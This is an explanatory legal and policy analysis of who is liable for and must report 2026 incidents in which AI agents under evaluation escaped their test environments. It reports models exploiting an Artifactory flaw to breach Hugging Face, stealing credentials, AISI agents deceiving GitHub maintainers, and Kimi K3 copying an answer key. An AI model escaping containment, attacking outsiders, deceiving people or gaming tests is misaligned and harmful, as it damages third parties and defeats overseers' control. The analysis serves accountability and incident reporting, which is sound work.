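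Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is no easier to apply. Its basic offence requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), thinks nobody at OpenAI had that intent. A more serious offence covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. The firm identifies a possible gap in the law and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm should be a crime.

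### What could each party have foreseen?

To prove negligence, the affected party need not show intent but must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and caused its loss. BTO Solicitors' *When AI goes rogue* suggests asking who had control, what safeguards existed and whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen the risk.

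Before July 2026, a developer could argue that nobody expected a model to leave a test and attack a real company. OpenAI would struggle to argue this, given its warnings from May onwards. Anthropic had a better case, because it had seen only milder forms of the behaviour and didn't know about the January incident. But it was already foreseeable that a program told to break into computers might break into the wrong ones if it could reach them, so an affected party would not need to prove that Anthropic could foresee biased reasoning in a model. The same argument applies at least as strongly to Irregular, whose business was building the networks.

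AISI's agents began attacking outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, suspects that AISI's main regret is not having introduced live monitoring immediately after that disclosure. He considers AISI responsible because the operation was its own.

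Since then, it has become much harder for anyone to argue that nobody could have known of the risk. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that further incidents would make it easier to argue that harm was foreseeable. Evaluators who leave a network open today must explain why they thought it was safe. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to remove a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it. This is good advice for a careful company, but the same record could prove that a careless one knew the risk.

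Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers developers and evaluators, though a firm that only built the test network might argue that it did not develop, modify or use the system. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or blame each other.

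An affected party may also struggle to recover its costs. American and English courts generally do not award negligence damages for financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage. Yet the main cost of a break-in is often the staff time spent investigating it. The CFAA allows victims to sue for such costs, but only if they prove a violation of the Act, including the intent it requires. A company that can prove only carelessness could therefore have to bear the costs itself.

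The real-world harm was small, though Martin understates it a little when he calls it "negligible; arguably it is zero". The models took credentials, deleted a user's account and read one person's private information. Even so, few lawyers would take on a novel case against a wealthy company for a few days' wages.

### Lawsuits and inquiries up to December 2026

Two lawsuits have been filed specifically over the incidents. Both concern OpenAI and Hugging Face, but Hugging Face brought neither. Both seek court orders instead of compensation for a victim, which avoids the problem of small damages.

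Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST accuses the company of breaking California's hacking law and wants the court to forbid unauthorised access, including by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit".

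LASST faces two obstacles. The first is showing that it was injured, since it was not a victim of the hack. It claims injury from the dozens of staff hours it spent briefing regulators and others about the incident. California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury in a 2023 case about a medical association, so this claim has some chance. The second obstacle is that the hacking law covers only someone who acts "knowingly". Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from blaming its agents, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew what they were doing.

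On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance, a claim that does not depend on who accessed what. He argues that the company's practices endanger infrastructure and the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the risky practices. He also accuses the company of unfair competition and of misleading the public about safety, according to *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

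Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the breach. On 28 September it asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing models without independent oversight.

Other officials have opened inquiries:

- Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it may have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).
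- Alabama, one of the fifteen, announced its own investigation on 24 August, as Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports.
- Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate inquiry in September and called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

No prosecution was publicly known by early December, although Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement and President Trump had ordered prosecutors in June to prioritise hacking cases involving AI. None of the three lawsuits names Anthropic, Irregular or AISI. The Record asked Anthropic and Irregular in July whether any affected organisation was considering legal action, and neither answered (*Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*).

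### Who pays under a contract?

The affected party sometimes has its own contract with the tester. AISI's agents used GitHub accounts, and GitHub confirmed that they had broken its terms. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says breach of platform terms may be the most immediate legal claim in that incident. But the claim would belong to GitHub, and the maintainer whom the agent tried to deceive had no contract with AISI.

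Contracts between the testing organisations mainly determine who bears the cost in the end. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. Suppose a company wins $2 million from a developer after an evaluator left a network open. If the evaluator had agreed to indemnify the developer, the developer would pay the company and then recover the $2 million from the evaluator. The company could still sue either of them, because it never agreed to the indemnity, and it would probably choose the one with more money.

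An indemnity is worth only as much as the party giving it can pay. A small nonprofit could not cover a large claim without insurance, and insurers may exclude tests run with safeguards off. California law also bars insurers from paying for losses that the insured caused wilfully. The terms developers and evaluators have agreed are not public.

Each party could indemnify the other against losses from the parts of containment it controls. If the evaluator had to cover all losses, only large firms could afford to test. The developer could also pay for the evaluator's insurance, as long as a poor test result for the model didn't affect the cover.

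Where no contract settles liability, for example between an evaluator and the developer of a model it downloaded, Penningtons Manches Cooper's *AI liability enters the real world* predicts that the parties will dispute negligence. Open-weight licences are meant to prevent such disputes, and common open licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 supply the material "as is" and disclaim liability for damage. Such a disclaimer could stop an evaluator from recovering its own losses from the developer, but it does not bind a third party who never accepted the licence.

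A third party who sues the developer would have to show that it was careless in publishing the model and that this caused the harm. Causation is harder to prove because the evaluator chose the test network and may have altered the weights. Suing the evaluator will usually be easier, especially if the developer is abroad and a judgment against it would be hard to collect.

### When the evaluator is a government

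AISI is part of a British government department. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 lets people sue the government in English courts for wrongs its employees commit, so someone harmed by a test could bring a negligence claim. The government itself generally cannot be prosecuted unless a statute allows it, but individual officials can be.

An American harmed by a test would have more trouble suing at home. US law generally protects foreign governments from lawsuits, except for some wrongs committed in the United States. In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), an appeals court dismissed a Maryland resident's claim that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware, because part of the alleged wrong took place abroad. AISI's lawyers could make the same argument about agents directed from Britain.

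CAISI would have a different defence because it is part of the US government. People can sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. That exception might cover a decision to accept the risk of open internet access for the sake of a realistic test, but it probably would not cover forgetting to close a connection.

If a government evaluator is immune from being sued, a claimant may sue the developer that supplied the model instead, even though the developer did not run the test. Governments could avoid this by agreeing in advance to compensate outsiders harmed by their tests, without requiring proof of negligence. The payments would have been small in 2026.

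### A safe harbour for evaluators

A safe harbour is a promise of legal protection for people who meet certain conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Yong and colleagues, 2024) found that developers' terms of service discourage honest safety research, because researchers fear that a developer will suspend their accounts or take legal action. The paper proposed that developers promise to do neither if researchers act in good faith, protect privacy, and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

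The case for this is strong because developers have an interest in discouraging unflattering research, and a threat to sue can work even if the claim is weak. A later policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, described developers' practices as inconsistent, opaque and burdensome, and warned that researchers had to wait for unresponsive access programmes or risk losing their accounts. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that American copyright law protects some security research, but that good-faith research on other aspects of AI has no clear protection under either copyright or hacking law.

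One objection is that a safe harbour would also protect testers who are careless about containment. Good faith is about motive, and everyone involved in the 2026 tests seems to have had good motives. AISI's agents deceived members of the public, but AISI was trying to measure a danger to the public, so it would have qualified for protection if good faith were the only condition.

How serious this objection is depends on who grants the protection, because nobody can waive a claim that belongs to someone else.

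| Who grants the safe harbour | What it can waive | What it cannot waive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own claims against the evaluator, and its right to suspend the account | Claims by affected parties, platforms and other developers; prosecution |
| Prosecutor, through a published policy | Prosecutions that the office would otherwise bring | Civil claims; cases brought by other prosecutors |
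| Legislature | Crimes and civil claims under its own law | Crimes and claims under other countries' laws |

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers, so their plan would not have taken away the right of Hugging Face or a GitHub user to sue. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research, which it defines partly as research designed to avoid harm to the public. An evaluator who left a capable model connected to the internet without live monitoring might not meet that definition.

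The objection is strongest against a statute, since only a legislature could take away an affected party's claim. A well-drafted statute could protect evaluators from developers' lawsuits and from prosecution for testing the model itself, but would still require them to pay for harm to outsiders.

Protection from prosecution could also depend on containing the test adequately and promptly notifying anyone affected. These conditions should apply only when the model can act on outside systems. A researcher who asks a chatbot thousands of questions to see whether it gives dangerous advice does not need a sealed network, and requiring one would deter the people the safe harbour is meant to protect.

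## Who must report an incident, and to which country's authorities?

Reporting laws can bring an incident to an authority's attention even if the company that the model attacked never sues. The AI laws of the European Union, California and New York require the developer to report incidents. General cybersecurity laws mostly require a report from the organisation whose own systems or products have the problem. An independent evaluator usually fits neither description, so it may owe no government a report under any of these laws, even if it watched a model break into another organisation's server and knows more about the attack than anyone else.

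| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | European AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
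| California's SB 53 | Developers that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, as in California |
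| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, once its final rule takes effect | Operators of critical infrastructure | A substantial cyber incident on their own systems | 72 hours | CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency |
| UK NIS Regulations | Operators of essential services; online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services | An incident that seriously affects the service | 72 hours | The sector's regulator or the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) |
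| China's incident-reporting measures | Organisations that run networks in China | Incidents graded "relatively major" or worse | One to four hours for most organisations | Usually the provincial cyberspace office |
| China's vulnerability rules | Makers of software and hardware in China | A security flaw in their product | Two days | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |

### The EU AI Act

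Article 55 of the EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A break-in does not qualify by itself, but it might if the model copied personal records, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, or if the model destroyed something valuable.

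The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a way to show that they comply, and it is more specific. Its deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

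A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events and the developer's response. The root-cause analysis can follow. The developer updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The five-day deadline fits the 2026 incidents best, but it is unclear exactly which breaches count as "serious". Latham & Watkins lists the reporting criteria among the questions the code leaves open. The code binds only companies that have signed it. ITPro reported that OpenAI and Google agreed to it and Meta refused. Anthropic also signed. Developers that have not signed still have a duty to report under Article 55, but without fixed deadlines.

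The Act may not cover pre-release tests at all. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. A developer could therefore argue that an accident during a pre-release evaluation is outside the Act. Against this, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, and the code calls for them to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The argument from Article 55 is the stronger of the two, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act.

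The exemption is a strong defence if the developer never released the model, but a weak one if the model was already on sale in Europe. Models released shortly after an accident fall in between. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the duty to report would be weakest for tests of unreleased models with their safeguards turned off, when developers know least about what the models will do.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required it to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it was. OpenAI was sensible to file anyway, because a company that waits for certainty about the law will miss a five-day deadline.

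The duty has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The summer's incidents happened just before that date. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, the AI Office asked both companies for more information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

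The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open that month, or they could slip into January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the cases go ahead, they should produce the first official answer on whether an escape from a test falls under the Act.

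Article 55 does not bind evaluators, so they do not have to report incidents. They can choose to, and under the code, developers should make it easy for third parties to report incidents to the developer or the AI Office. An evaluator that retrains a model can become the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties, but probably not if it keeps that version to itself.

A developer that publishes a model's weights still has a duty to report incidents. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they carry systemic risk. The duty applies wherever the developer is based, as long as the model is on the EU market. It is harder to apply in practice to downloaded models, because the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident, which may never happen.

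Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) drafted detailed guidance on that duty, but the draft does not cover Article 55. For general-purpose models, the Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Developers can use a template to see what to write, but not to decide whether an incident is serious enough to report.

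### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gets at or steals the model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
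- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The legislature cited the dangers of AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among its reasons for passing the law, but a model can break into several companies without coming near these thresholds.

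The remaining clause, on deception, applies only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Researchers deliberately tempt models to deceive them, and without this exception a developer would have to report every success and might run fewer such tests. But the exception should not apply if a model deceived its developer to get round the monitoring in a capture-the-flag exercise, because "this behavior" would be the deception and the exercise is designed to elicit hacking.

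The clause would not cover most incidents in outside tests, for a different reason. It requires the model to use deception "against the frontier developer" and subvert that developer's own controls. In AISI's July test, the controls belonged to AISI, and the agents deceived outsiders. The clause might have applied if the agents had directed the same conduct at Anthropic's monitors.

Whoever trained the model must report an incident, so an evaluator has no duty to. An evaluator can report voluntarily, because the Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public. However, the office doesn't have to review those reports, as it does developers' reports. A developer could also respond to an unwelcome report by refusing the evaluator access to its next model. The law protects certain employees of developers from retaliation, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points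 out that evaluation providers get no such protection.

The law excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. An incident during a CAISI test might therefore be exempt from the duty to report even if it did great damage.

SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models or mention where a developer is based. The computing threshold may matter more for foreign developers. A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters it uses at a time, multiplied by the number of word fragments in its training data. A model using 100 billion parameters at a time and trained on 30 trillion fragments would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU would presume that this model carried systemic risk, but SB 53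 would cover it only if it used more than five times as much computing. Developers above the threshold must report whatever their revenue, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

New York copied most of this. The governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the same definition of a critical safety incident, including the wording on evaluations, but shortens the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. The 72 hours start once the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, so a slow investigation does not extend the deadline.

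The New York act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. An evaluator in New York that downloads a Chinese model could bring the model under the act, but the Chinese developer would still have the duty to report. The act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm, and in an outside test the developer would probably blame the evaluator.

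Both state laws keep reports confidential. In California, the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and the state may redact what it shares with legislators (CalMatters, 2025). California will publish anonymised summaries from 2027 and New York from 2028, but evaluators will learn little from them about other people's accidents.

The federal government may also try to block both laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so developers must comply with them until a court or Congress overrides them.

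### American federal rules and pending bills

US federal law has no general duty to report AI incidents. The nearest equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must put into effect through a rule. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved the target to May 2026. Nobody is required to report incidents under the Act until a final rule takes effect.

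Even with a rule in force, the act covers attacks on the reporting company's own systems. It could require a power company to report that a model had broken in, but not the evaluator whose model did so. Listed companies must also tell investors about a material cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A break-in that causes a third party a few days' work is unlikely to be material to a large developer.

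The October practices from NIST and its partner agencies ask evaluators to notify the government, but they are voluntary. In Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require AI companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. That ability would help to end an incident but would not notify the authorities of it.

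### Britain

Britain has no statute that requires developers or evaluators to report an incident because it involves AI. Its Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations do require incident reports from essential services, such as energy and water, and from some digital services. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, notes that this duty can apply even if no personal data is involved. The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add an initial notice within 24 hours.

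The duty to report depends on how the incident affected the provider's service. The ICO's *Report a NIS incident* tells digital service providers to consider whether an incident impaired the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, and whether users suffered significant losses. A cloud company whose customer's AI agent attacks someone else would usually answer no to both, because its own service keeps working. The NIS regulations do not distinguish open-weight from closed models, or tests from ordinary use.

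AISI fell into none of the categories. It still briefed the National Cyber Security Centre on the day it discovered its agents' behaviour, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. As a government body, AISI had the right contacts and little reason to fear the regulator, advantages that a small private evaluator lacks.

### China

China's deadlines are the shortest. Since November 2025, organisations that run networks in the country have had to report cyber incidents graded "relatively major" or worse. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour, and most other companies have four. A leak of more than one million people's personal information counts as relatively major, as does a direct loss of more than five million yuan (about $700,000).

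These measures apply to networks in China. A Chinese developer whose own test damaged its network or another Chinese company's could be involved in a report within hours. But if a foreign evaluator runs the developer's model abroad and the model attacks a foreign company, the measures require no report. An evaluator working in China would be subject to them as the operator of its own network. Operators must also have contracts that require their security contractors to tell them promptly about incidents. No other law in the table extends the duty to contractors in this way, and a similar requirement would suit environment builders well.

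China has had separate rules on security flaws since September 2021. A company that supplies software or hardware in China must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it. It is unclear from the rules whether a model's tendency to leave its test environment counts as such a flaw. The rules also forbid people in China from giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Western security specialists have long worried that the ministry's database lets Chinese intelligence agencies see flaws before they are fixed.

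### Which of the 2026 incidents had to be reported?

The case for having to report the Hugging Face incident is strongest in Europe and less clear in California. OpenAI's models got round their own developer's controls, but breaking out through a software flaw is not necessarily deception. California would have to show deception, and also that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

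Whether European rules require Anthropic's incidents to be reported depends partly on the model involved. The exemption for testing probably covers the internal research model, which was unreleased, and the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 used in the January test. It is less likely to cover a model that was already on the market. The impact must also be serious, and the Opus 4.7 incident, in which the model took credentials and reached live user data, comes closest to meeting that condition.

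Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July. If the code's five-day deadline applied, the report was due by 29 July, one day before Anthropic told the public. A California report would have been due by 8 August. For the January incident, the deadlines would have run only from August, when Anthropic found it. All these deadlines run from discovery or awareness, so they never start if a developer misses an incident because it doesn't read its transcripts.

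| Incident | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Probably, but lawyers disagree | Probably not; the deception clause is arguable |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 in Irregular's environments | Arguable; depends on release dates and on what "serious" means | No |
| Anthropic's research model and early Opus 4.6 | Probably not, because of the exemption for testing | No |
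| AISI's July test | Probably not, since AISI knows of no resulting harm | No; the agents deceived outsiders, not the developers |
| Meta's model in an outside test | Probably not, if the model was still in development | No |
| Kimi K3 copying an answer key | No | No |

The RAISE Act uses California's definition, so it would not have changed the right-hand column. The affected companies may have had their own duties under cybersecurity or data-protection law, depending on where they were and what the models took.

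It is reasonable not to require reports of some of these incidents, such as a model looking up answers on GitHub. The lack of a requirement is harder to defend for AISI's test, where outsiders' vigilance prevented harm. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because a near collision and an actual one often have the same causes. Under the EU's code, developers should include related near misses in a report on a serious incident, but the code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss that occurs alone.

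### One test, four countries

Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese developer's open-weight model and tests its hacking ability on servers rented in Britain. Somebody has left the network open by mistake. The model finds a German machinery maker with 400 employees, enters through an unknown flaw in its remote-access software, and copies design drawings and some personnel files. The American company notices the next morning and stops the run, but the German company is still unaware of the breach.

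**The American evaluator** has the transcript and knows what happened. It did not train the model, so neither the EU's AI Act nor the state laws require it to report. The federal infrastructure law does not apply either, because nobody attacked the evaluator's own systems. It is not one of the services that Britain's NIS Regulations cover. It therefore has no duty to report the incident, except possibly under data-protection law because personnel files were copied.

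**The British cloud host** provides a service that the NIS Regulations do cover. But its service kept working and its customers lost nothing, so it has no incident to report.

**The Chinese developer** may have to report to the AI Office if its model carries systemic risk, is on the EU market, and caused serious harm. It can only report an incident it knows about, and nobody has a duty to tell it. Neither California nor China would require a report, because the theft of some drawings is far below California's threshold and no incident occurred on a Chinese network.

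**The German company** has the clearest duty to report, although it did nothing wrong. Germany applied the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive to many medium-sized manufacturers in December 2025. If an incident could cause severe disruption or financial loss, the company must send the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The theft of the drawings might meet that test. The company would also have to tell a data-protection authority about the personnel files. But these deadlines start only when the company learns of the break-in.

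**The maker of the remote-access software** has had reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act since 11 September 2026. It must report an actively exploited flaw within 24 hours of learning about it, again within 72 hours, and once more after fixing it. The act defines active exploitation as the work of a "malicious actor", and it is debatable whether an evaluator's misdirected agent is one. A cautious company would report anyway, because an attacker could use the same flaw.

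So if the evaluator tells no one, the authorities may never hear of the incident. If it tells everyone involved, they could receive nine reports: four from the German company (three to BSI and one to a data-protection authority), three from the software maker, and two from the Chinese developer to the AI Office. The evaluator would not have to file any of them. 2B Advice's *Serious AI incidents* (2025) notes that the Commission wants to avoid double reporting between the AI Act and other EU laws, but the Commission's proposals concern high-risk systems, so they would not help here.

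The reports could also contradict each other. Suppose the German company discovers the break-in by itself and has 24 hours to send a first warning. It sees an unknown attacker on a British server using a previously unknown flaw, and may reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service. BSI and its British counterpart could spend days investigating that theory while the transcript that explains the break-in is in an American office.

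European and Chinese law also conflict directly. Developers who sign the AI Office's code agree to provide a root-cause analysis that covers the inputs and any failed safeguards. They may remove information where other EU law requires it, but the code has no exception for foreign law. If the transcript reveals the undisclosed flaw, the Chinese developer could break Chinese law by sending the transcript to the AI Office. The developer may not have signed the code, but the AI Office could still request the information under the Act.

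The evaluator can avoid most of this conflict by sending details of the flaw only to the software maker, the German company and BSI. Its report to the Chinese developer can describe what the model did but omit those details, because the developer needs to know that its model left the test and attacked a real company but doesn't need working instructions for the break-in.

Reporting would work better in this example if the model were a closed one from Anthropic or OpenAI. The developer would have its own record of the model's outputs and staff who handle such reports, and it would have committed to the code's five-day deadline. But if the developer had not yet released the model, it could still argue that the AI Act did not apply.

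### Sharing reports between countries

No international body runs a dedicated channel through which governments must share AI incident reports. The most obvious candidate to run one is the network of government AI institutes described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany takes part only through the EU, and China is not a member.

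The network has so far concentrated on measurement. Its first guidance document covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting the best performance out of a model, and keeping logs. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should share as much as possible about their methods while withholding dangerous details, such as cyber datasets. The same approach would work for incident reports, and the institutes already know each other. But most are research bodies with no duty to receive reports and no staff on call at night.

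In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. The European Commission wants its rules for high-risk systems to align with the OECD's work. If the AI Office, California and New York also accepted reports in this format, a developer could write one account and send it to all three. However, the OECD cannot make anyone file a report, and its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases mainly from news coverage, will miss incidents that nobody has disclosed.

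In its 2023 Hiroshima process code of conduct for advanced AI, the G7, which does not include China, asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents. Participating companies describe their practices in a public questionnaire managed by the OECD. The answers show whether a company has a procedure for incidents, but the questionnaire was never meant for sending urgent warnings between countries.

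Laws can also limit which governments receive incident reports. SB 53 allows California to send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may send them to "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. If California received a report about an attack on a German company, the safest way to get it to the German government would be through the US federal government.

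Cybersecurity agencies have better connections. Their response teams exchange warnings every day, and FIRST, a global association of such teams, has members in all four countries in the example, including China. These teams can trace a server, reach its owner and handle an unfixed flaw discreetly. They may know little about AI, but in the first hours the German company needs somebody to close the hole in its network more than an explanation of the model's reasoning. An evaluator in this position should call its own national response team and BSI on the same day, and report on the model's behaviour only after reading the transcript.

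## Who tells the people and organisations that were affected?

The German company in that example cannot change its passwords or warn its staff until somebody tells it about the break-in. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York require developers to inform an authority, but not the victim. In 2026, the organisations running the tests usually contacted affected parties within about a week of finding an incident. The longest delays came before anyone had noticed the incidents.

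| Incident | Event | Detection | Notification | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI, 19–20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| Accounts on four other services, same attack | July | OpenAI, by 28 July | Under way on 28 July | 28 July |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 27 July; one organisation later | 30 July |
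| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | By September | September |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August |
| Meta's model in an outside test | Not known | Not known | Not known | August |
| Kimi K3 copying an answer key | By 6 August | Frontier Security, by 6 August | AISI, privately, about the sandbox; date not known | 6 August |

### How OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face

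OpenAI ran this test itself, on its own servers, to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. The test machines could fetch software packages through an intermediary program called Artifactory but were not supposed to have any other internet access. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used it to get online. They collected access tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed. They then uploaded a dataset designed to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets while processing it, and later used a similar method to run their own commands. They ran code on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

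*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, flagged it, and its staff shut the agents out. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken in. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it advised users to replace their access tokens.

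OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and staff began stopping the test. On 20 July, they searched files that the agents had stored on an outside service and found Hugging Face credentials.

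OpenAI told Hugging Face about the credentials so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two that its attacker had taken. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies had been investigating the same attack, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

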